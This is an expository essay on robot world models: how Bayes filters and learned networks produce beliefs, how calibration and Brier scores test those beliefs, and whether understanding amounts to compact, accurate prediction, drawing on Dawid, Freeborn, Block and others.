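# Robot World Models: Calibrated Prediction and Claims of Understanding

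## How a robot updates its beliefs, and what calibration measures

A robot's world model is the software that predicts how the surroundings will change, based on their current state and an action the robot might take. The robot also keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states the surroundings could be in. It needs one because cameras, range finders and touch sensors are noisy and detect only part of a scene. For example, a drawer can look the same in a camera image whether it is latched or free to slide.

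People who build robots sometimes also say that a robot *understands* its surroundings. It is hard to judge whether this adds anything to the claim that the robot's probabilities are accurate without knowing how the robot arrives at those probabilities and in what sense they can be accurate. The mathematics of both is fairly settled, and most of it is older than the learned systems that engineers now apply it to.

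### Predict, then update

The standard method for maintaining a belief is the Bayes filter, an algorithm that revises the belief each time the robot acts or senses. In the notation of the textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2005), $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $u_t$ is the robot's action and $z_t$ is the sensor reading. An engineer supplies a motion model, $p(x_t \mid u_t, x_{t-1})$, which gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a sensor model, $p(z_t \mid x_t)$, which gives the probability of each reading in a given state.

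The predict step uses the motion model alone:

$$\overline{bel}(x_t) = \int p(x_t \mid u_t, x_{t-1})\, bel(x_{t-1})\, dx_{t-1}$$

For every state the world might now be in, the filter adds up the ways of getting there, each weighted by the probability of its starting point. The bar marks a belief that does not yet include the new reading. The update step then brings the reading in:

$$bel(x_t) = \eta\, p(z_t \mid x_t)\, \overline{bel}(x_t)$$

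In Bayesian updating, the filter multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the reading given that state, then rescales the results by the constant $\eta$ so that they sum to one.

The textbook's worked example is a robot facing a door that is either open or closed. The robot starts with no information, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each. Its noisy camera reports "open" with probability 0.6 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is closed. The robot first does nothing, which leaves its belief unchanged, and then gets a reading of "open". The update multiplies 0.5 by 0.6 for the open door and 0.5 by 0.2 for the closed one, giving 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.4, gives a probability of 0.75 that the door is open and 0.25 that it is closed.

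Next the robot pushes the door. A push leaves an open door open and opens a closed one with probability 0.8, so the predicted probability of an open door is 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. The camera again reports "open". The products for an open and a closed door are 0.57 and 0.01, so the belief in an open door rises to about 0.983.

The largest changes in the robot's belief here come from one weak reading and from the push. Thrun and colleagues remark that motion usually reduces a robot's knowledge, because wheels slip and motors are imprecise, but this push increases it, because the door will probably end up open whether it started open or closed. The camera is right more often about closed doors than about open ones, yet an "open" reading is the stronger evidence, because it is three times as likely when the door is open as when it is closed. A "closed" reading is only twice as likely when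 the door is closed as when it is open. If the second reading had been "closed", the robot's belief that the door was open would have dropped only to about 0.905.

According to the textbook, whether a 0.983 belief that the door is open is enough to act on depends on how serious a mistake would be. It gives the comparison of an autopilot with a 0.983 chance of not crashing. A robot that rounds its belief up to certainty and drives toward the door ignores the uncertainty that gave it a reason to slow down.

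The 0.983 also depends on the figures the engineer entered. If the camera actually mistakes a closed door for an open one 40 percent of the time, not 20, the same steps give 0.945. The door would then be closed in about 5.5 percent of such cases, three times as often as the robot's belief implies, and the filter's calculations would not reveal the error. The derivation also assumes what Thrun and colleagues call a complete state, meaning that once the state is given, earlier readings carry no further information about the next one. They concede that no realistic robot has a complete state. If glare from a window caused the first misreading, it will probably cause a second, and the filter will count the same evidence twice.

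### Learned world models

Robots rarely face problems as simple as a door with two states and known probabilities. Nobody can write down the motion model for a gripper closing on a crumpled bag, so engineers train a neural network to supply it. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the modern usage of "world model" to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module trained to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

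The usual design has four parts, which the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory lays out in *Physical AI* (2026), a long monograph on the field. An encoder compresses the history of observations and actions into a *latent state* $z_t$, a list of numbers with no fixed human labels. A learned transition takes the latent state and a proposed action and produces the next latent state:

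$$\hat z_{t+1} \sim T_\theta(\cdot \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $\theta$ is the network's trained parameters, and the hat marks a prediction. A decoder can turn the predicted state back into something like a camera image, and another readout estimates quantities such as the chance that the grasp holds. The transition replaces the hand-written motion model, and the encoder does roughly what the filter did.

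PlaNet, a 2019 system that later designs built on, splits the latent state into two parts. According to *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), one part follows deterministically from the previous latent state and action, so it serves as memory. The network draws the other part at random from a distribution that depends on the memory. In the drawer example, the memory can record that somebody pushed the latch an hour ago, while the random part allows the latch to be caught in some simulated futures and free in others.

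A world model can simulate a future of any length by taking each predicted state as its next input. This simulated future is called a *rollout*. To plan, the robot's software generates candidate action sequences, runs a rollout for each, scores the outcomes and executes the first actions of the best sequence. *Physical AI* assigns the scoring and the choice to a planner separate from the world model. Engineers can also use a world model to train a *policy*, the rule by which the robot chooses actions, on simulated experience.

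During a rollout, the model receives no sensor readings, so it has no update step to correct its predictions. If each step has a 99 percent chance of getting the relevant facts right and mistakes are never corrected, only about 60 percent of rollouts are still right after 50 steps. Real errors are less regular, but Lu and colleagues warn more generally that accurate prediction over a short horizon does not guarantee sound behaviour over a long one.

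Replacing the hand-written models with a trained network also removes the guarantee that the output is a probability. In the door example, 0.95 is a probability because the filter derived it from other probabilities using the rules of probability. A network's output isn't derived this way. *Physical AI* cautions that "calling a vector a belief does not by itself give it probabilistic semantics", and that learned filters only approximate the Bayesian recursion, even when their architecture resembles it. When a trained network outputs 0.95, the robot might succeed 95 times in 100, or 80, and the only way to find out is to compare the network's outputs with actual outcomes.

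### Chance and lack of data

The door robot's model gives a push a 0.8 chance of opening a closed door. That figure could come from 800 successes in a thousand pushes or from four successes in five pushes. A standard rule for estimating a success rate, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely, gives the next push a $(r+1)/(n+2)$ chance of success after $r$ successes in $n$ tries. That is 0.80 after the thousand pushes and 0.71 after the five. The predictions are close, but the plausible range for the underlying rate is about 0.77 to 0.82 after a thousand pushes and about 0.36 to 0.96 after five.

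*Aleatoric* uncertainty is the spread that remains even when the rate is known, and *epistemic* uncertainty is the spread due to limited knowledge of the model. More pushes shrink the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. A robot that has made only five pushes therefore has reason to practise on more doors, or to ask a person, before relying on the push. If it has made a thousand pushes and 200 failed, it has reason to keep a second plan ready.

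*Physical AI* also distinguishes uncertainty about the current hidden state, such as whether the latch is down. Another look or a gentle tug may resolve this uncertainty without new training data. The paper's advice on rollouts follows from the same distinctions. Simulating ten thousand futures from a model fitted to five pushes produces a smooth histogram but adds no information about how doors behave.

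The boundary between chance and ignorance depends on the model, because the monograph defines aleatoric uncertainty as variability "unresolved at the chosen modeling level". Perhaps the 200 doors that stayed shut all had stiff hinges. A model that includes hinge stiffness can predict most of these failures, while one that omits it has to treat them as chance. Much of what follows depends on cases like this.

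### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

A forecaster is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes how to test this, using weather forecasting as its running example. An evaluator groups days with similar forecast probabilities, finds the share of days in each group on which it rained, and plots that share against the forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The evaluator doesn't need to know the "true" chance of rain on a particular day, or even believe that one exists, so the test can be used for robots that never meet the same situation twice.

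Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Dawid notes that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day is calibrated. That forecaster lacks *resolution*, which measures how much forecasts differ between cases that turn out differently.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes in both. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

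$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster uses only a few distinct values, stating $p_k$ on $n_k$ occasions, and that the event happens on a share $\bar y_k$ of those occasions and on a share $\bar y$ of all $N$. The score then splits exactly into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar y_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2 \;+\; \bar y(1-\bar y)$$

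The name "reliability" can mislead newcomers because the term is a penalty, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. The uncertainty term does not depend on the forecaster. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* explains that it equals the score of a judge who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event.

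Suppose a robot tries to grasp and lift 100 boxes. It lifts 45 of the 50 light boxes and 15 of the 50 heavy ones, so 60 attempts succeed. Forecaster A is a program that outputs a success probability of 0.6 for every box. Forecaster B outputs 0.9 for light boxes and 0.3 for heavy ones. Both are calibrated, but B has the lower average squared error. A's squared error is 0.4² for each of the 60 successes and 0.6² for each of the 40 failures, which averages to 0.24. B's squared errors add up to 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.5 for the light boxes and 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09 = 10.5 for the heavy ones, which averages to 0.15 over all 100.

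Forecaster C outputs 1.0 for light boxes and 0.2 for heavy ones. These probabilities are too extreme, so C is not calibrated.

| Forecaster | Output | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 for every box | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.9 light, 0.3 heavy | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 1.0 light, 0.2 heavy | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

C is miscalibrated but still scores much better than A. It is also easy to fix, because replacing each of its outputs with the frequency observed at that output turns C into B. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this kind of recalibration to give one reading of the decomposition, in which reliability is the score of the issued forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones (0.16 − 0.15), and resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score (0.24 − 0.15).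 Recalibration cannot turn A into B, because A always gives the same output.

The difference between A and B affects how many boxes the robot drops. Suppose the robot attempts a lift whenever the forecast exceeds one half and otherwise calls a person. With A it attempts all 100 lifts and drops 40 boxes. With B it attempts 50 and drops 5. C leads to the same lifts as B under this rule, but its forecasts of 1.0 would cause trouble in a planner that weighs the severity of a failure by its probability. The planner would give no weight to a failure with probability zero, however severe, yet five of the lifts that C forecast at 1.0 failed.

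Whether A is calibrated also depends on how the cases are grouped, so a claim that a robot is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the groups. A is perfectly calibrated when cases are grouped by its forecasts, but when they are grouped by weight, it is 30 points too pessimistic about light boxes and 30 points too optimistic about heavy ones. *Scoring rules*, a statistician's online note, writes the decomposition with cases grouped by the data available to the forecaster instead of by the forecast. If those data include the weights, A has a reliability penalty of 0.09 and a resolution of 0.09, and the total is still 0.24.

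For quantities such as a distance or a force, a model usually predicts a range, and *coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the range. Dawid treats it as calibration for intervals, so three quarters of the ranges given at 75 percent should contain the actual value. Coverage has the same weakness as calibration. A model can reach the target with ranges so wide that they give almost no information about where a box will land. It can also reach 90 percent overall by covering every light box but only 80 percent of an equal number of heavy ones. Coverage measured under one policy may not hold under another, because a new policy brings about new situations.

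All of these measures are imprecise when the sample is small. Fifteen successes in 50 heavy lifts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.44, so they are fairly weak evidence that B's 0.3 is accurate. If a robot outputs a different probability every time, someone also has to sort the outputs into bins before computing the split, and the choice of bins affects the result.

### Why a Bayesian's confidence in its own calibration proves nothing

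A robot's calibration has to be measured even if the robot updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory demands. Dawid proved a theorem that seems to guarantee that such a robot's probabilities will eventually match the frequencies, but the theorem gives no such assurance.

The theorem concerns a forecaster who is *coherent*, meaning that the forecasts obey the laws of probability and so never commit the forecaster to a set of bets that is certain to lose. The forecaster starts with one probability distribution, $\Pi$, over everything that could ever be observed. Each day the forecaster learns what happened, updates, and states a probability for the next day's event. Now choose a test set of days by any rule at all, provided that the decision to include a day uses only what the forecaster knows beforehand. Let $p_k$ be the share of test days up to day $k$ on which the event happened,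 and $\pi_k$ the average forecast on those days. If the test set grows without end, then with $\Pi$-probability one

$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0.$$

This holds because the forecast is $\Pi$'s average for the outcome, given everything the forecaster knows. The expected gap between tomorrow's outcome and tomorrow's forecast is therefore zero *according to* $\Pi$. In the long run, such gaps cancel out. The result also covers interval forecasts and narrowly defined test sets, such as "rainy days on which the forecast for tomorrow is between 0.28 and 0.32".

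The theorem holds "with $\Pi$-probability one", and $\Pi$ is the forecaster's own distribution. It therefore shows only that every coherent forecaster, even an absurd one, is certain of being calibrated. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and so by the theorem is also certain of being calibrated. Because every coherent forecaster has this certainty whatever the weather does, it is not evidence that a particular forecaster is right about the weather.

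Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they consider tomorrow's maximum equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and that over many days 80 percent of the maxima exceed it. Under $\Pi$ these were independent tosses of a fair coin, so the forecaster has to attribute the result to luck and keep forecasting the same way. Dawid found this hard to accept because he favored Cromwell's rule, which says not to give probability zero to anything that might really happen. Under his theorem, a coherent forecaster must give probability zero to long-run miscalibration, even though it is common.

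Choosing a different starting distribution doesn't avoid the problem, because Oakes (1985) showed that none is self-calibrating in Dawid's sense. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, illustrates why with an adversarial Nature that makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. It then always snows on the low-forecast days and never on the others, so the forecasts cannot match the frequencies on both groups. Belot also proves that, in a topological sense of "typical", every forecasting method fails to be calibrated on typical sequences of data.

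If we cared only about the boxes in a warehouse, I think the mathematics alone would make this less worrying than it sounds. Topological typicality describes the space of all possible sequences, and it gives no reason to think that warehouses produce the awkward ones.

 

Belot objects to the idea that rationality requires certainty of success at a task where failure is typical among the possibilities considered. He sees no special problem for a practising statistician.

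Whether a coherent forecaster is actually calibrated also depends on the world. Dawid describes one case in which calibration follows. The forecaster uses a family of models, gives each a nonzero weight, and the family includes the process that generates the data. The forecasts then approach the true probabilities. For the door robot, this would require that the software can represent the camera's real error rates and that glare does not link one error to the next. Coherence guarantees neither condition. Feedback also matters. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a coherent assessor who learns every earlier outcome always expects to be calibrated, whereas one without that feedback expects it only under a further condition. A robot that sets boxes on a conveyor and never learns which ones fell lacks that feedback.

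Dawid thought the dilemma was harmless for a constructed statistical system, because its makers never regarded it as infallible and will change or discard it once its predictions conflict with reality. A robot is such a system, and its makers can compare its logged forecasts with what happened and override its confidence where the two differ.

### How builders now speak of understanding

The discussion so far has not needed the word "understanding", since a number is enough to show that Forecaster B has better resolution than A. Yet some builders now put understanding first. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai team behind *Physical AI*, defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing resources. The team wants such a model to explain what is happening and why, as well as predict what will happen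 next.

The roadmap distinguishes two uses of the term "world model". Some researchers value a world model for its internal representation of objects, relations and mechanisms, and treat prediction mainly as a way to train that representation. Others judge it by how well it predicts what happens next. The team believes that "understanding should be primary and prediction should be in service of it". It argues that a model that generates plausible futures may still be a poor basis for controlling a robot, because it may fail to identify the hidden state, causal structure or uncertainties that matter for an action. Prediction remains important because comparing simulated futures with actual events shows whether the representation is right.

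That argument works well against video generators that make good-looking but wrong predictions, but it is less clear that it works against accurate prediction. A model that misses the latch will mispredict what happens when the robot pulls, and over enough pulls this will worsen its Brier score.

*Physical AI* treats understanding more concretely, as "a set of testable abilities": identifying objects and their relations, recognising which mode a system is operating in, telling apart the variables that control what happens next, and identifying what the present evidence cannot determine. A fluent explanation is not enough. For example, a model of a valve must distinguish the command to open, the valve's mechanical position and the resulting flow, and a model of grasping must distinguish a closed gripper from a secure hold.

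One merit of this standard is that a robot can fail it, but most of the listed abilities seem to be forms of forecasting. In practice, distinguishing a closed gripper from a secure hold means giving different probabilities for what happens when the arm rises. Identifying what the evidence leaves open means avoiding extreme probabilities where they are not warranted. Both documents come from one laboratory, and the roadmap reports no consensus on what a world model is, so neither settles how the field uses the word.

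The monograph includes a case that distinguishes accurate prediction from understanding. If every heavy container in the training data is red, colour predicts lifting success as well as weight does. A version of Forecaster B that used colour would score the same 0.15 as one that used weight, until someone repainted the containers. If two robots' probabilities have been equally accurate on every case checked so far, can one robot understand its surroundings while the other does not, and if so, what is the difference between them?

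## The view that understanding is accurate prediction from a compact model

According to a tradition in psychology, computing and philosophy, a system understands its surroundings if it predicts well across many conditions from a model much shorter than the data the model accounts for, and understanding involves nothing more than this. Suppose two robots predict the outcomes of lifts equally accurately, but one has stored the outcome of every lift it has seen, while the other works outcomes out from a short rule about weight and grip. On this view, only the second robot understands lifting.

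### From small-scale models to compression

The psychologist Kenneth Craik set out an early version of this view in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He proposed that an animal carries a small-scale model of the world in its head and tries out actions on the model before acting. A robot that plans by comparing rollouts does more or less the same. The model need not look like what it stands for. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, one of Craik's examples, was a machine of pulleys and wheels that worked in the same way as the tide in the respects that mattered. Craik required a "similar relation-structure" between model and process, a phrase that Queloz and Beckmann (2026) take up in *Why We Care About Understanding*.

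Later writers made the size of the model the main point. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin said that "comprehension is compression". The reason, according to Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose predictive module gave "world model" its modern usage, is that a system does not have to store what it can predict. The standard example comes from astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler found three laws that let anyone calculate those positions, and future ones, from a few numbers for each planet.

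### How prediction shortens a description

Information theory links prediction and compression exactly. The *surprisal* of an outcome is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to that outcome. An outcome with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, one with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about ten bits. A well-chosen code can record a sequence of outcomes using almost exactly the sum of their surprisals in bits, so better forecasts let the same outcomes be recorded in fewer bits.

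Anyone who wants to read such a record also needs the model, so its full length is

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits it takes to write down the model $M$, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number it takes to write down the data $D$ for a reader who already has the model. The model compresses the data if this sum is smaller than $L(D)$, the length of the data written out in full.

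A string of 1,000 letters that repeats ABABAB, with three misprints, takes 1,000 bits to write out at one bit per letter. The rule "A in odd places, B in even places" might take 50 bits to state, and each misprint takes about 10 bits to locate, for a total of about 80 bits. The roughly 30 bits for the misprints can also be calculated as surprisal. If the model gives each letter a 0.997 chance of following the rule, the surprisal is 0.0043 bits for each of the 997 regular letters and 8.4 bits for each misprint, which adds up to just under 30 bits.

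The same arithmetic applies to a robot's log of a thousand pushes on closed doors, 200 of which failed. Forecasting a 0.8 chance of success for every push shortens the log from 1,000 bits to about 722. Suppose that 210 of the doors have stiff hinges, and that 190 of those stayed shut, while only 10 of the other 790 did. If the reader already knows which hinges are stiff, a model that uses stiffness shortens the log to about 173 bits. The extra rule takes a few dozen bits to state and saves about 550. The saving comes from the same source as better resolution in a Brier score, but the Brier score does not penalize a forecaster for the size of its model.

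Description length also fits with Bayesian updating. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives

$$-\log_2 P(M \mid D) = -\log_2 P(M) - \log_2 P(D \mid M) + \text{constant}$$

If a model's length is minus the logarithm of its prior probability, the model with the shortest total description is also the most probable after updating on the data. Preferring compact models then means giving them higher prior probability.

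### Why nothing seems to be left over

A model that greatly shortens a record is very unlikely to do so by luck. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 letters made from A and B, but fewer than $2^{971}$ descriptions of 970 bits or less, so fewer than one string in 500 million can be shortened by 30 bits or more in any language fixed in advance. A system that reproduces a long record from a short model has therefore captured some regularity in it. The model also has no room to store each answer, so when the system correctly predicts new cases, it must be computing the answers.

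Defenders can then ask the critic what is missing. Queloz and Beckmann describe a mechanic who knows that a faulty thermostat can block the coolant and make the engine overheat. She can predict what will fail, what would happen if a part were different, and which repair will work. A compact model that gets these predictions right seems to have everything we wanted from the mechanic. Ilya Sutskever, who helped develop today's language models, similarly argues that a system cannot reliably predict how a detective story ends without some grasp of its facts, lies and motives.

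In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used description length to define when a pattern is really present in data. He printed frames of 900 black and white dots, all showing the same five dark bars under different amounts of random speckle. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. When the speckle is light, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits, but in the worst frame the list is so long that this method saves nothing. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can find that description. He used this definition to address a larger question, whether people really have beliefs. He argued that when we attribute beliefs to one another we are tracking a real pattern in behaviour, and that the practice rests on its enormous predictive power.

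Dennett was explaining when a pattern is real, whereas Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) uses compression to explain understanding itself. By his definition, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more contextually useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. He insists that this ability is what understanding means, not just a result of it. For example, a student who has just crammed for a logic exam may be able to recite a proof of 20 or 30 steps. Wilkenfeld, who teaches logic, has never memorised the proof but can rebuild it from a few basic facts and methods.

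Unless predictions must also hold up in new cases, the definition can favor a model that fits noise, and Wilkenfeld accepts this consequence. Suppose 22 noisy measurements follow a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial may fit them so closely that recording it takes less space than recording the quadratic together with all 22 errors. Wilkenfeld grants that, for those data alone, the polynomial gives more understanding. The quadratic does better when the aim is to generate accurate information about future data. Queloz and Beckmann accordingly define the goal as a short description of future data. Since those data aren't available yet, a learner has to use past data instead, with a penalty on long models to guard against fitting the noise.

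### Freeborn's account

Freeborn (2026) gives the most detailed version of this view for neural networks in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He calls his account deliberately thin. It leaves out causal mechanisms, and he does not claim it captures the strongest kinds of scientific understanding.

On this account, a system understands some property of a target insofar as it meets four conditions. It contains an internal model adequate for the purpose at hand. The model tracks the property without memorising it. Stable links, which Freeborn calls *bridge principles*, connect the model's terms to what they stand for. Finally, the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

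In a robot, the bridge principles would include the camera, the routine that turns pixels into network inputs, and the routine that turns the network's outputs into a forecast about a box. Freeborn counts them only if they are fixed at deployment, run automatically and are part of the system's own competence. Otherwise an investigator could always find a mapping afterwards that made a network's numbers look like knowledge. So the system that understands is often the whole pipeline, not the trained network alone.

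He offers two tests for memorisation. One asks whether predictions stay the same when irrelevant features of the situation change:

$$\hat p(S, \omega) \approx \hat p(S, \pi(\omega))$$

Here $\hat p(S,\omega)$ is system $S$'s prediction in situation $\omega$, and $\pi$ is any change that leaves the structure behind the property intact. The other question is whether the length of the system's strategy grows in proportion to the number of training examples, as a list of answers would.

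These tests distinguish the two robots, one of which forecasts lifts by weight and the other by colour. Their forecasts have been equally good because every heavy container so far has been red. Both rules are short, so description length does not separate them. Repainting a container, however, would change only the colour robot's forecasts, since the weight would stay the same. The colour robot has this sensitivity even if nobody ever repaints a container. Freeborn says that such a shortcut compresses noise instead of signal. He also admits that which changes count as irrelevant depends on our interests, so somebody has to specify them before the test can begin.

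In one of four examples of what the account accepts as understanding, Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 adjustable parameters on 262,144 points in the space around a ring-shaped surface, or torus. Each point came with a single number, and the data included nothing about the overall shape. The surface reconstructed from the network's output still had exactly one hole. The example fits his conditions less neatly than he suggests, because he describes the routine that extracts the surface sometimes as part of the system and sometimes as the investigator's tool. Under those conditions, this decides whether the system or a person derived the hole.

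In another example, a network fitted curves of sky position against time to Brahe's observations of Mars. It reproduced the data and some real periodicities but had no representation of an orbit. A version with Kepler's geometry built in recovered an eccentricity of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093.

The clearest case is addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by 113. Following experiments from 2022 and 2023, Freeborn trained a small transformer on 60 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of those right but still failed on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to almost perfect. A Fourier analysis of its scores then showed a few strong frequencies, as expected from a rule that depends only on the sum, whereas scores from a table of unrelated answers would tend to spread across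 many. The improvement on unseen pairs depended on weight decay, a training penalty on large parameter values that pushes a network toward simpler solutions.

Freeborn's remaining example is a 2023 study by Li and colleagues of a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Li's team could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of about 2 percent. When they altered that activity to encode a different position, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in that position.

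Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis states that networks usually pick up real regularities in pieces, rather than understanding things the way Kepler did. The variables inside a network seldom match the natural variables of its subject, and a small, harmless change to an input can push it across an internal boundary and change how the network behaves. He cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each good for some sums, instead of a general method. He argues that such patchworks are common because flexible networks have many of them available, step-by-step training tends to find them early, and there is little pressure on the network to reorganise once the training error is low. He adds that much human skill, such as catching a ball, is probably piecemeal too. If he is right, asking whether a robot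 understands its warehouse is too coarse a question, because it may understand how rigid boxes slide but have only a patchwork of heuristics for bags.

### The stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann offer a counterexample to Chaitin's dictum. A stenographer could compress Brahe's catalogue into a much shorter book by using shorthand and abbreviating recurring terms, but this would do nothing to explain the planets.

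Wilkenfeld answers a similar worry by pointing out that his account is about people, who would rarely find it useful to encode a proof by patterns in its symbols. But he acknowledges that such an encoding might be very useful for a computer, so his reply does not help anyone who wants to use compression as a test of understanding in robots.

Queloz and Beckmann, who think we care about understanding because it helps us decide whom to trust, have a reply that does apply to machines. Shorthand exploits regularities in the notation, so it would also shorten other texts in the same notation, but it cannot predict where Venus will be next month. Kepler's laws can, because they exploit regularities in how planets move. Even a program that makes .zip files exploits a real regularity, which is that some strings of symbols recur in a file. The useful question is therefore *which* regularities a compression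 depends on. For this reason, Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding and deny that the two are identical.

This answers the objection, but we can learn nothing from description length until someone has specified what the data are about. In robotics, for example, a video of a drawer may consist mostly of wood grain and shadows, with the latch taking up only a few pixels. A world model trained to predict whole frames can save far more bits on the grain than on the latch. It could compress the video very well and still give a poor estimate of the probability that the drawer will open. Compression is evidence that a robot understands drawers only if the model compresses information about how drawers behave.

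### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a human being, but Block held that all the intelligence would belong to the programmers who compiled the conversations. A robotic version would store the best possible forecast for every history of sensor readings and actions, so it would have excellent calibration and resolution without having a model of anything.

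If accurate prediction were enough for understanding, Block's table would understand. Requiring a compact model excludes the table, because its $L(M)$ is at least the length of the data. Dennett similarly argues that transmitting a 900-dot frame by a name such as "F" is no improvement on sending the dots if the system has a name for every possible frame, because the names must then be up to 900 bits long. Freeborn treats memorisation as the limiting case of zero compression, where the model grows with the number of examples instead of with the complexity of what it describes.

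The table would also be impossible to build. There are $2^{900}$ possible frames of 900 dots, or about $10^{271}$, and the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. A robot with such a camera could not store an entry for every frame, let alone for every sequence of frames. Any real robot that predicts well over a wide range of situations therefore has to compress.

Block knew that his machine was physically impossible but thought its possibility in principle was enough. If that is enough, the example is still a problem for the view. An imaginary table with every answer right would pass Freeborn's test of irrelevant changes. The only objection to it would be its length, and it is unclear why length should matter if no prediction is ever wrong. A defender can reply that, among machines that can exist, compact models are the ones likely to keep working in new cases. That gives engineers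 a good reason to care about compactness, but it makes compactness a sign of reliable prediction, not part of what understanding is. The defender could instead say that working out an answer is better than looking it up even when the answers never differ, but then accurate prediction is not all that matters.

### The kidnapped robot

Bayesian updating redistributes probability among the states that a robot's software already represents. It cannot add a state, and a state with probability zero stays at zero, because zero times anything is zero. A critic can argue that understanding includes the ability to notice that one's whole model is wrong, and that accurate prediction within a fixed set of hypotheses does not show this ability.

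The textbook by Thrun and colleagues discusses a standard example in robotics, the kidnapped-robot problem. A robot is tracking its position on a map of a warehouse when somebody carries it to the far end of the building. The robot still assigns a high probability to its old position.

The cause is easiest to see in a *particle filter*, which represents a belief as a finite set of guesses, or particles, about the robot's position. Suppose all 1,000 particles are near the loading dock, where a typical sensor reading has a probability of 0.3. After the move, the readings have a probability of only 0.002 at every particle. The update multiplies every particle's weight by 0.002, but rescaling the weights to sum to 1 cancels this factor, so the belief stays the same and the evidence that something has gone badly wrong is lost.

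The textbook's repair uses the number that rescaling throws away. The software keeps a slow and a fast running average of how probable the readings were before rescaling. When the fast average drops below the slow one, the filter replaces some particles with positions drawn at random from the whole map, in the proportion

$$1 - \frac{w_{\text{fast}}}{w_{\text{slow}}}$$

If the slow average is 0.3 and the fast one has fallen to 0.06, random positions replace 80 percent of the particles. Suppose one of the new particles lands in the right place, where the next reading has a probability of 0.3, compared with 0.002 at the positions of the other 999. That particle carries about 13 percent of the belief. After another such reading, ignoring any further random particles, the true position has about 96 percent of the belief.

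Defenders of the compact-prediction view can treat a robot's failure to allow for being moved as an ordinary failure of prediction. An outcome with probability zero has infinite surprisal when it happens, so description length already gives the largest possible penalty to a model that ruled it out. Adding the hypothesis that someone may have put the robot anywhere on the map lengthens the model by a few bits, but it shortens the total description the first time somebody moves the robot.

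But the random particles cover only positions on the map. If somebody carries the robot to a different building, the filter cannot represent its true position, and the readings may stay improbable wherever the particles land. The low average shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction avoids this limit by giving some probability to every computable hypothesis, but no machine can carry out the full calculation.

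Freeborn meets the same difficulty in his Mars example, where the network found the eccentricity only because he had restricted it to Kepler's kind of orbit. He concedes that this weakens the result, but replies that Kepler also searched within a limited family of curves. The reply is partly fair, but Kepler had first given up the combinations of circles that earlier astronomers used, and neither the network nor the particle filter does anything similar. A defender can say that Kepler was then discovering a new model, which is different from understanding the world through a model one already has. If so, a robot can understand its surroundings only within the range of possibilities that its makers or its training gave it.

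## The view that understanding is knowing what an intervention would change

The compact-prediction view can tell the robot that predicts lifts by weight from the one that predicts them by colour, but only after a person has specified that paint makes no difference to lifting. Several philosophers and computer scientists hold that understanding means knowing facts like this. On their view, a robot understands a warehouse if it knows what depends on what there, and can therefore work out the results of changes nobody has made yet.

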